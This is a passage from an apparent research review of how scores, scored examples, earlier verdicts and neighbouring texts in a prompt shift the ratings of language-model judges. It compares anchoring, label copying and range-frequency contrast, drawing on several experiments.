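1. The anchors compete. Anchor i gets a goodness score G<sub>i</sub> = −|M − A<sub>i</sub>| + H·B<sub>i</sub>, where M is the impression of the new item, A<sub>i</sub> is the remembered magnitude, B<sub>i</sub> measures how often and how recently the person has used that category, and H is the weight of this history. The probability that anchor i wins is exp(G<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(G<sub>j</sub>/T), where a larger T makes the choice more random.
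2. The person compares the new item with the winner and corrects the response by up to two categories if the difference is large. The corrections tend to be too small, so the rating stays too close to the winner's category.
3. The chosen category becomes easier to retrieve, and its typical item moves some way toward the new item.

The correction matters because memory is unreliable in this model. With nine evenly spaced anchors, no history and an item exactly in the middle, the model retrieves the right anchor only about 32% of the time and each of its neighbours about 21%.

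In the third step, two effects push ratings in opposite directions. In a run of mostly long lines, people use the high categories often and retrieve them more easily, which raises later ratings. But most of the lines they call a 5 will also be long for a 5, so their idea of a typical 5 gets longer. A line they would have called a 5 earlier now seems short and may get a 4. Feedback suppresses this second effect because the correct labels keep people's idea of each category from shifting.

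Petrov and Anderson ran two experiments in which students rated the distance between two dots from 1 to 9. In one, 24 students learned the correct answer after each trial, and their ratings were 0.14 points higher in blocks of mostly long distances than in blocks of mostly short ones. In the other, 40 students got no feedback, and their ratings were 0.21 points lower in the mostly long blocks. These effects are small, and the experiments also differed in the number of distances, nine against 451. But Petrov (2011), in *Category rating is based on prototypes and not instances*, tested the same people with and without feedback and again found that feedback changed the context effect. The overall direction was assimilation in one data set and contrast in the other, so the influence of feedback is better established than either direction. Lyu and colleagues also found that feedback reversed their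 participants' shift.

Scores attached to examples resemble feedback because they give the judge a correct label for each text. Under this model, a judge's scores should therefore shift toward the scores of scored examples and away from the texts in an unscored batch. Petrov also tested a rival model that stores every past item separately and always produces assimilation. The rival model failed to fit the human data, but a language model judge might behave more like it because the judge has every example word for word in its prompt.

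*Recency Effects as a Window to Generalization* (Jones, Love and Maddox, 2006) most clearly separates the effect of an item from the effect of its label. In most experiments on learning categories, the same item always has the same label, so the two effects can't be told apart. Jones and colleagues assigned labels partly at random, so the same item could appear with different labels. The previous item pushed perception of the next one away from itself. The previous label pulled the next response toward itself when the two items were similar, but this pull weakened as the items became less similar and reversed when they were very dissimilar. Huang and colleagues found these same opposite effects for a face and its rating, and the Jones study adds a role for similarity. If judges resemble people here, a score on an example similar to the target should have more pull than the same score on a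 very different text.

After people rate an extreme item, their next rating can move away from the first number, whereas anchoring would pull it closer. In *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, Brewer and Chapman (2003) had students rate extreme hazards in percent before rating moderate ones. They found contrast rather than the assimilation that anchoring on the students' own earlier numbers would have produced. The contrast appeared only when both ratings concerned the same dimension, such as likelihood, and only for the first moderate hazard. This suggests that in a batch, the influence of an extreme answer might fade as soon as an ordinary one follows it.

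### Label copying

Another explanation, label copying, concerns how language models produce text, so it cannot come from research on humans. Label copying is a model's tendency to repeat the scores that are most common or most recent among its examples. A model can do this without comparing any texts or revising its opinion of the target.

The layout of a prompt with scored examples makes copying likely. The prompt might contain an answer followed by "Score: 8", another answer followed by "Score: 8", and then the target followed by "Score:" and a blank. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and in repetitive documents an earlier entry is often a good guess for the next one. Copying can be sensible when the examples are a random sample of the answers to be graded. If most of them earned an 8, an uncertain judge should lean toward 8. Copying leads to errors when a developer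 has picked the examples to illustrate the scale, because their scores don't reflect how common each level is.

People do something similar when they have little else to go on. In a guessing experiment by Engler that Jones and colleagues describe, two responses were correct equally often, but people chose one of them 60% of the time just after it had been correct and 40% of the time just after the other had been. The history term in Petrov and Anderson's model, which favours frequent and recent categories, has much the same effect. Language models also use softmax, the formula from step 1, to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, so raising the score for the token "8" would make the model more likely to choose it in the same way. The shared formula is only a convenient way to describe copying, and doesn't show that models remember scales as people do.

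A judge scoring a batch can copy its own earlier scores as it would copy example labels. Petrov and Anderson cite experiments in which people's responses followed the previous correct answer when they had feedback and their own previous answer when they had none. A judge that gave the first three items in a batch 8s might keep giving 8s for the same reason.

### Rival predictions for a judge prompt

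The table assumes a target that would score about 5 out of 10 with no examples in the prompt. A plus means the score rises, a minus means it falls, and a zero means it stays the same. The column for range-frequency theory is based only on the example texts and leaves out anything the judge might infer about the scale from their scores.

| Added to the prompt | Range-frequency theory | Anchoring | Label copying |
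|---|---|---|---|
| Good texts without scores | − | 0 | 0 |
| Good texts with high scores | − | + | + |
| Good texts with low scores | − | − | − |
| A high bare score | 0 | + | 0 or + |

Developers mostly write prompts like those in the second row, where good examples have appropriately high scores. Here the accounts predict opposite shifts, which can cancel out much as they did in the face ratings. A rise or fall in the judge's scores would show only whether the examples' scores or their texts had the larger effect, with a rise pointing to the scores and a fall to the texts.

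Prompts that pair good texts with low scores can't separate the three accounts, because all three predict that the target's score will fall. Ordinary calibration predicts the same, since an excellent answer with a score of 2 is evidence that the grader is strict. These prompts are useful when compared with the second row, which uses the same texts. Any difference between the target's scores must then come from the numbers, whether through anchoring, copying or calibration.

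The row without scores isolates contrast with the example texts, since only range-frequency theory predicts a change there. The bare score isolates the effect of the number, but it is an imperfect substitute for an example's score because "Prior score: 9" is a claim about the target itself, while a 9 on an example describes another text.

The bare score also offers the best chance of distinguishing anchoring from label copying, but only if models copy only scores attached to examples. A model might also repeat any number that follows the word "score", which is why the table lists "0 or +". In that case, the spread of the scores is more informative than their average. Suppose a judge gives an answer 6 when nothing else is in the prompt, and averages 7 over many runs when the prompt contains a 9. If most of the scores are 7s, the number has shifted the judgment part of the way toward 9. If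 two thirds are still 6s and one third are 9s, the judge is probably copying.

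## Do scores shown in the prompt pull a judge's ratings toward them?

A low score in the prompt lowers the scores given by most of the judges that researchers have tested. A judge might be anchoring on the number, copying it, or inferring from it that someone else found fault with the answer. Most of the experiments leave at least two of these explanations possible.

### A low earlier score

For their test of bare scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored these texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were three versions of the prompt:

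1. The task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The same, plus a note that the answer is a revision.
3. The same, plus the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers ran every combination of judge, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how much the output varies). About 185,000 of the 192,000 calls returned a usable score. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

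| Judge | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
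| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges lowered their ratings toward the low prior scores, although two barely did. The intervals show how much each result depends on the choice of texts, so Claude's wide interval means that the prior score affected some texts far more than others. Changes in pass rate don't always match changes in average score. Gemma-2-9B lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average but passed 5.7 percentage points fewer answers. Its pass rate fell more than DeepSeek-R1's, presumably because more of Gemma's scores were close to 4. The two increases at the bottom of the table could be due to chance.

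Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Llama family, the smallest model's ratings shifted most, the middle one's did not shift, and the largest one's hardly shifted. The kind of task mattered more than model size, with an average shift of −0.05 for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three. Temperature made no clear difference.

A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 can only move down, so any disturbance could look like a pull toward a low number. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score without metadata was between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the limit at the top of the scale doesn't explain the result.

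A more serious problem is that the third prompt adds an attempt number and a differently worded block of metadata along with the prior score. For one creative text that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the first prompt, 4.80 with the second and 4.36 with the third. Almost a third of the drop therefore came from the revision note alone. The rest could come from the prior score, the attempt number or both, and the researchers say that separating them would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

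All the prior scores were also below the pass mark, so the prompt implied that an earlier judge had rejected the answer or a previous version of it. A judge could mark the answer down for that reason, whatever the exact number was. The experiment also doesn't show whether a high prior score would raise a judge's score.

### Does the size of the number matter?

A prior score of 1 should lower the judge's score more than a prior score of 3.9 if the judge anchors on the number, but the two should have the same effect if it only reacts to being told about a rejection.

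For the creative text, the second description fits better. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 100 times with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9) and recorded the probability of each possible first digit in its score. Without metadata, the probability of a 5 was 93%. With a prior score, the probability of a 4 was practically 100%, and it hardly changed between the lowest prior score and the highest. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of it. The two larger Llama models barely reacted to the metadata at all, so their similar ratings across prior scores are weak evidence of a threshold.

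The first digit is a coarse measure, however, because 4.1 and 4.9 both start with a 4. In a second test, the same judge, GPT-4.1, rated a summary with the same four prior scores. It gave the summary an average of 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with it. Each extra point in the prior score raised the judge's score by 0.27.

This is close to what simple anchoring would produce. The four prior scores average about 2.5. A judge that weighted them at 27% and its own 4.25 at 73% would average 3.77, close to the observed 3.82. The 27% weight is also not far from the roughly one third in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Each test used only one text, so it's hard to say which response is typical of GPT-4.1, let alone of other judges.

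### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

The test with the summary was mainly about ways to reduce this pull. In one condition, GPT-4.1 was told to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In another, it was told to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Added instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Rise per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
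| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift. Step-by-step analysis increased it by almost half and nearly doubled the influence of the number's size. This fits the idea that an anchor changes which features of an answer the judge picks out, since a longer analysis gives the anchor more opportunity to have that effect. But part of the increase arose because the analysis raised the scores given without metadata, while the scores given with metadata stayed almost the same.

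With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the judge's ratings, but they still shifted by nearly half a point. Perhaps the metadata lowers scores both through the number, which the judge can ignore when told to, and through the impression that the answer has already failed, which is harder to ignore. If so, an engineer who checks only whether higher prior scores lead to higher ratings would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

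The warning worked better when the prompt showed categories instead of numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance, each labeled by humans as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the items afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. With a revision note but no label, it corrected 23.0%, about the same as when it judged the items afresh.

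For the other 219 items, which the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it gave the prompt's wrong label to 17 of the 167 items it had previously judged correctly. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 62.6%, a drop too close to the original one to call an improvement.

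### Scores attached to examples

When the score belongs to an anchor example, contrast with the example's text may be at work as well.

Li and colleagues tested five judges on about 4,800 responses from BiGGen Bench and FLASK, two benchmarks that supply a reference answer with a score of 5 for every question. To create references for scores 1 to 4, either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of the score, and the other model checked the fit. If it found a mismatch, the process started again.

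Adding the reference with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of the judges' scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. The average change, counting unchanged scores as zero, was 0.41 to 0.77 points on the five-point scale. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen3) tended to give scores close to that score.

A reference text that scored 1 is poor, so contrast with it should raise the target's score. The judges lowered it instead, which suggests that the attached score affected them more than the text itself. This result is consistent with both anchoring and label copying in the table of rival predictions. Calibration could also explain it, because seeing what earns a 1 may correct a judge that had been scoring too high.

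The pull was much less obvious at the top of the scale. A reference answer scored 5 didn't lead to a disproportionate number of 5s, and it gave the best agreement with human ratings of any reference. Perhaps contrast with an excellent answer cancelled the pull of the high score. Or perhaps the judges used the reference for its content, since an answer with full marks shows what a correct response contains more reliably than an answer scored 2. Li and colleagues changed the text and the score together, so their results can't separate these explanations.

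### Frequent and recent labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described both forms of label copying in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), before LLMs were used as judges. They studied GPT-3 and called the two forms majority label bias and recency bias.

In one test, a small version of GPT-3 sorted film reviews into positive and negative after seeing four examples. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, the last label outweighed the majority, and the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although only half were. The same model also answered factual questions after seeing four examples. Half of its answers repeated one of the example answers, when only a quarter should have. It overused the first two by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

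Zhao and colleagues also replaced the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave the label "positive" a probability of 62%. Contrast with the examples can't explain this preference, because there was no review to contrast with them. Part of the preference may come from the word "positive" itself, because GPT-3 also favored words that were common in its training data.

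*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) looked for the same biases in a task much closer to judging. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 scored 72 essays by English learners on a five-point rubric. The method section describes 118 prompts, one without examples and 117 with one to three scored essays, though the abstract mentions 119. The example essays had been rated low, medium or high by experts, and the prompts showed these ratings as scores of 2, 3 and 4.

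Recency was the stronger bias. In the most affected version of GPT-3.5, the regression coefficients imply that ending the examples with a high-scoring essay instead of a low-scoring one raised the scores by nearly 0.4 points. The effect was 0.06 points or less in the three GPT-4 versions. The number of examples with each score had smaller effects, which didn't always pull ratings toward the more common score. One version of GPT-3.5 gave slightly higher scores when more of the examples had low scores, which looks more like contrast than copying. Yoshida found no significant majority effect on GPT-4's scores.

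Other work also suggests that stronger models copy labels less. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, repeated the test with film reviews and found that the majority effect was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned models, which are given extra training to follow requests.

The effect hasn't disappeared, though. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example images with diagnoses, then asked about new ones. The share of new skin lesions that the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the share of examples labeled malignant. GPT-4o and Gemini did much the same with collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but Claude declined to answer too often to be included in that test.

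The models also tracked labels within groups. When malignant examples were more common among patients with dark skin than among those with light skin, the models predicted malignancy more often for patients with dark skin, by up to 30 percentage points. A model that merely repeated the most common word would treat both groups alike. In these models, a label's influence depended on how similar its image was to the new one, much as Jones and colleagues found for people.

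### A history of verdicts

Judges can also be influenced by verdicts that look like their own. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models yes/no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was a healthy choice. Each model judged 63 items, each on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items, whose verdicts appeared in the conversation as the model's own answers. Temkit had written these verdicts in advance, and they were accurate. They were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest.

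Temkit reports an overall effect of d = −0.17 (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) and describes it as a pull toward the prevailing verdict, but the detailed results don't support that description. For the two skewed histories, Temkit measures the change in the share of whichever verdict the history favors. For balanced histories, it measures the change in the share of "no". The table converts all three into changes in the share of "yes".

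| Earlier verdicts | Reported shift | Change in "yes" verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | +11 |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10 |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5 |

The judges said "yes" more often after every kind of history, and most often after a run of "no". The overall figure averages the three reported shifts, although one has the opposite sign convention. Temkit's other data are consistent with the converted figures. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code, its average probability of starting with "yes" was 13% without a history and rose after both kinds of skewed history. An appendix lists five comments that the same model rejected ten times out of ten without a history and accepted ten times out of ten after a mostly negative one.

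The main effect is that judges become more lenient after any history of judgments. The length of the conversation isn't the main cause, because fifty trivia questions with answers, which Temkit tried with two models, had a much smaller effect. The mix of verdicts had an effect of about six points, the difference between the first and last rows. It moved judgments away from the majority verdict, while label copying would move them toward it.

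Leniency could also explain why Temkit found assimilation on some items and contrast on others. Judges moved toward the history's majority verdict when it was right for the item and away from it when it was wrong. An increase in "yes" verdicts on good items would count as assimilation after a mostly positive history and as contrast after a mostly negative one. Verdicts on clearly bad items barely shifted on average.

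The effect was larger on items where the judge was unsure. It averaged d = −0.15 on items that received the same verdict every time without a history, and −0.36 on those where the verdict varied most. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest models in the study, it was −0.17, half the effect for GPT-4.1 Nano. These values all use the same mixed measure, so they show which judges and items are sensitive more reliably than they show the direction of the shift.

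Temkit found that the shift did not grow as the number of earlier items rose from 5 to 50. How this bears on the frequency principle depends on the judge's prior context. A borderline item that follows nine bad items and one good one is better than nine of its ten neighbours, so its frequency value is 0.9. After 45 bad items and five good ones, it is better than 45 of 50, so the value is still 0.9. The basic formula therefore predicts that the shift will not grow with the number of items if the proportions of good and bad stay the same.

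For a judge with a prior context, a longer skewed history should have a larger effect. If what the judge already knows counts as much as ten items, a history of five has a third of the total weight and a history of fifty has five sixths, so the effect should more than double. The flat curve implies that the prior context has almost no weight or that the shift depends little on rank. The balanced histories favor the second explanation, because they reduce the borderline item's frequency value from 0.9 to about 0.5, yet the share of "yes" verdicts differed by only one point.

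A frequency effect could still be hidden in these data. Every bad item in a history came with a "no", so after a mostly negative history, contrast with the bad texts would raise the probability of "yes" while copying the verdicts would lower it. The curve also wasn't flat for Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability of "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 items, by 4 points after mostly negative histories and 13 after mostly positive ones.

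Temkit also tested whether the position of the skewed verdicts matters, by putting five mostly negative turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50. The shifts were nearly identical (−0.36, −0.39 and −0.38). But a completely balanced history of the same length had already produced shifts of −0.30 and −0.45 in the two models tested, or about −0.38 on average. The five turns apparently added nothing to the shift, so the test doesn't rule out a recency effect.

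### Anchoring or copying?

Literal copying explains little of the effect of bare scores. When the prompt included prior scores of 1, 2 and 3, GPT-4.1's ratings fell from 5 to somewhere above 4, so the model didn't start repeating the scores it was shown.

Preiss and Yang (2026) ran a broader test in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*. Three open models reviewed 98 health research papers and scored them from 1 to 4. They reviewed each paper with each of the four possible scores in the prompt as a guide. The final score matched the guide in 32% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. A judge that ignored the guide would match it 25% of the time, because one of the four guide scores always equals the score it would have given anyway. Exact copying can therefore account for only a small part of the scores.

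Even this modest influence isn't pure anchoring, because judges that moved toward the guide score were following instructions. The prompt described the score as the output of a specialised model and instructed the judges to treat it as a prior, departing from it only on substantial evidence. They also seem to have checked the guide against the paper. When the guide equalled the human reviewers' score, the judges gave that score 55% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 45% to 64% without a guide.

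When a correct guide led a judge to raise a score that had been too low, its written review usually contained more praise and less criticism than before. When the judge kept its low score, the review changed less. This is evidence against copying and scale distortion, and for the theory that an anchor brings matching features to mind. But Preiss and Yang grouped the reviews by whether the score had changed, and a model that writes a more positive review for any reason will tend to give a higher score after it.

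The case for anchoring is therefore moderate for bare scores, where the main alternative explanation is that the judge reasonably treats someone else's verdict as evidence. The case is weaker for scored examples, because copying explains the recency effects in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 at least as well as anchoring does, and explains the pull of Li and colleagues' low-scoring references about equally well.

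Studies of a model's internal workings might eventually separate the two, but they have the same problem. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced how an irrelevant number affects multiple-choice answers in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Low and high numbers acted through largely the same pathways within a model. Their measure compares the model's preference for the correct option with its preference for the option that corresponds to the anchor, so a model that simply copied the number would also count as anchored.

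## Do the other texts in the prompt push scores away from them?

They can, but the best evidence for this comes from old models. Newer experiments show that a judge's verdict often changes with the other texts in the prompt, but they don't show whether it moves toward those texts or away from them.

### Relevance scores after good and bad passages

Search engineers use LLM judges to score how well a passage answers a query. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these scores depend on passages earlier in the same prompt. The study used ten queries from a public test collection in which people had already rated each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full and exact answer).

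For each query, the researchers drew four or eight passages with a human rating of 2 as targets. One prompt listed the targets after passages rated 3, and another listed the same targets after passages rated 0. The judge scored every passage in the prompt. They repeated this 20 times per query with new draws.

The table shows how many points higher the targets scored after the irrelevant passages than after the excellent ones, averaged over the ten queries. Positive numbers mean contrast.

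| Judge | 4 earlier passages, 4 targets | 4 earlier passages, 8 targets | 8 earlier passages, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

These shifts are large for a scale with only four levels. In one of the most extreme cases, GPT-3.5 gave passages about the life cycle of fleas an average of 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight excellent ones. But for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4's scores moved toward those of the earlier passages (assimilation) in both set-ups with four earlier passages.

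Chen and colleagues call the effect threshold priming, after a similar finding with human assessors. They suggest anchoring may explain why it disappeared in Llama 2 70B. The judge may also have copied its own scores for the earlier passages, which would offset contrast with the passages themselves. The experiment can't separate these effects, but where contrast appeared, it must have been stronger than any pull toward the earlier scores.

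Range-frequency theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but greatly overestimates its size. In the set-up with four earlier passages and four targets, I use the human ratings as the measure of quality. After irrelevant passages, the targets are the best items in the prompt, so R is 1 and F is about 0.79 (averaging the ranks of tied items). After excellent passages, they are the worst, so R is 0 and F is about 0.21. With w = 0.5 and no prior context, the predicted scores are 2.7 and 0.3, a gap of 2.4. GPT-4's gap was 0.59, about a quarter of that. A strong prior context could explain the difference, especially as the prompt described in words what each score means.

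The result also fits the rival theories, because replacing excellent passages with irrelevant ones changes the endpoints, the ranks and the average at once. It shows that contrast can happen in a language model, but the judges are several generations old, so it doesn't show how common contrast is now.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of the earlier passages by telling the judges to imitate people who were high or low on one of five personality traits, because psychologists have linked personality to susceptibility to bias. They tested GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 on queries from two later test collections, in eight set-ups that varied the length of the batch and the quality of the targets. The best persona differed from judge to judge. The highly agreeable persona reduced the influence in all eight set-ups for both Llama models, but in none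 for GPT-3.5. The persona low in neuroticism was the most consistent across judges, reducing the influence in six of the eight set-ups for each.

The follow-up adds little as a replication. It counts the set-ups in which a persona did better than the default prompt, but doesn't give the size of the effect. It also measures the effect as an absolute difference, which doesn't distinguish contrast from assimilation. The researchers didn't check whether the scores stayed accurate, so a persona that made the judge give every passage a 2 would have counted as removing the effect completely.

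### Random batches of 25

Xie and Alanwar looked for any effect of the rest of the batch on an item's score, in either direction. They used 2,000 items from each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short answers to science questions, and predicting star ratings from the text of reviews. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters scored each item alone and in three random batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar then turned each score into a yes/no decision, such as whether an answer was correct or a review had at least four stars.

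The next table shows how many decisions changed when the same item appeared in a different random batch. For comparison, the last column gives the largest effect of a trivial change, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction.

| Task | New random batch | Trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 13–16% | 4–7% |
| Grading | 11–22% | 4–8% |
| Star ratings | 3–4% | 1–2% |

The prompts for grading and star ratings stated that each item is judged on its own, but the other items evidently still affected the judgments. Larger models were somewhat more stable. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions on harm and grading. Xie and Alanwar also cite work by Hida and others on screening studies for systematic reviews, in which 1–27% of decisions changed when items were judged in batches of 20 instead of singly.

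Star ratings were more stable because the task is easier. The judges still gave a different number of stars to 16–21% of the reviews, but mostly moved between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as four and five. On the two harder tasks, verdicts changed less often when the judge was confident in its verdict on a single item, but they still changed between batches 6–21% of the time.

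An accuracy check would not have revealed most of this. On harm and grading, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate positive from negative items, differed by at most 0.033 between batched and single-item grading. Batching can introduce errors on some items while removing them on others, so overall accuracy may barely change.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

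A decision depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. Suppose 1,000 answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 60. If the context moves each score two points up or down at random, about 20 answers (2%) cross the pass mark, although the shifts add only 0.5% to the variance of the scores. Doubling the shifts to four points doubles the number of changed decisions to about 40 and quadruples the added variance to about 2%.

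Xie and Alanwar derive this square-root relationship for scores that follow a bell curve. Let D be the share of the variance that comes from the context. If the threshold is at the median, two independent contexts lead to different decisions for a share of

arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

of the items, where the approximation holds for small D. A context that contributes 1% of the variance therefore changes 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. For harm and grading, they estimated that D was between 6% and 24%. The measure of accuracy falls roughly in proportion to D itself, which helps explain why it moved so little.

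Averaging also reduces the number of changed decisions slowly, because that number scales roughly with the square root of the variance from context. If a developer averages scores over nine independent contexts, the variance falls to a ninth, but the number of changed decisions falls only to about a third.

### Order, slot or neighbours?

To find out which part of the context matters, Xie and Alanwar changed the batches in four ways:

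| Change | Order of neighbours | Target's slot | Set of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neighbours | new | same | same |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same |
| Replace the neighbours | new | same | new |
| Draw a new random batch | new | new | new |

Subtracting one row from another isolates a single factor. For example, Qwen3-8B changed 14.9% of its harm decisions in a new random batch and 12.8% when the same batch was reordered. The remaining 2.1 points, or 14% of the changes, are therefore due to the set of neighbours, which the researchers call membership.

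On the underlying scale of scores, the order of the neighbouring texts accounted for 42–69% of the variation between random batches, and the target's position accounted for 9–32%. In a later experiment with more reorderings, which texts were in the batch accounted for 11–22% of the variation, with an average of 17%.

In the basic formula of range-frequency theory, a target's range and frequency values depend only on which items are in the context set, so reordering a batch should not change the target's score. The theory can therefore explain at most about a sixth of this variation, unless closer neighbours carry more weight than distant ones.

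Most random batches contain a similar mix of good and bad items, so an item's score depends little on which of them it is in. An item of median quality outranks between 10 and 14 of its 24 neighbours in about 70% of random batches. At w = 0.5, the difference between outranking 10 and outranking 14 moves its score by only a third of a level on a five-level scale. Its rank would change far more in a batch of mostly good or mostly bad items.

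Reordering a batch also can't undo the influence of which texts are in it. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52–60% of the disagreements between two random batches remained. This was partly because the batches contained different texts, and partly because a majority vote doesn't reflect how far each score lies from the threshold.

Voting over different batches also averages out the effect of which other items are in the batch, but it doesn't restore the verdict that an item gets alone. The majority of 15 random batches still disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8–18% of items, compared with 11–20% for one batch. Judging an item alongside others therefore changes the verdict systematically on some items. When the batch majority and the single-item verdict disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations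 of model and task, so the single-item verdict isn't always the more accurate one.

### Neighbouring texts and earlier verdicts

When a judge scores a batch, each text before the target could affect the target's verdict through its content or through the verdict the judge has already given it. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the judge just before it wrote its verdict on a target, edited the prompt or the earlier verdicts, and checked what it would write next. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and grading, swapping in that batch's texts changed 9–26%, and swapping in both changed 9–22%.

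Both the texts and the verdicts evidently affect the score, but their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Swapping only one of them creates a mismatch, such as a harmless comment with a high harm score, and the mismatch itself may disrupt the judge's scoring. Its verdict on the target tended to be less certain in such cases.

Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level also changed 8–54% of decisions, while raising them changed 5–33%. These figures don't show whether the target's score rose or fell. If it fell when the earlier verdicts were lowered, the judge may have been copying them, but if it rose, the cause may have been contrast with the lower scores.

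The whole study has the same limitation. It shows that judgments depend on the other items, but not that they consistently shift toward or away from them. Batching did change how strict some judges were overall. Gemma-4, for instance, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when judging them one at a time and 31% in batches. But this compares batches with single items, so it doesn't show whether good neighbours affect judgments differently from bad ones. An appendix describes another experiment with deliberately benign or harmful neighbours, but reports only how many decisions changed.

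### Ratings of money and chief executives

Two other studies come closer to the separate parts of range-frequency theory, although neither set out to test it on answers to be graded.

Under the range principle, ratings rise in a straight line between the worst and best items. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They described the ratings with a curve in which feeling grows with the amount raised to a power ρ. A ρ of 1 gives a straight line, while a ρ near 0 means that winning £0.20 feels almost as good as winning £12.

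When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi-K2.5, also rated all 40 gains and losses in a single prompt, and ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models rated the amounts one after another with their earlier ratings in view, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.56.

The near-straight line suggests a high range weight. Half of the gains were £2 or less, so a judge that followed the frequency principle would have spread out its ratings of these small amounts. Among the 40 amounts, a gain of £2 has a range value of 0.58 and a frequency value of 0.74. Its predicted rating is about 8 from range alone, 24 from rank alone and 16 from an equal mix. With Kimi-K2.5's ρ of 0.96 for gains, and assuming that £12 gets the full 50, the predicted rating is 9.

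Other explanations are possible. Each model served as 30 simulated participants, who all rated the same amounts but fell into a few groups with different slopes. If they had all stretched the amounts over the full scale, their slopes would have been the same. Some may have multiplied each amount by a convenient number, which is easy with money but impossible with essays. Marks and Vollberg also didn't change the largest or smallest amount, which would have tested the range principle directly.

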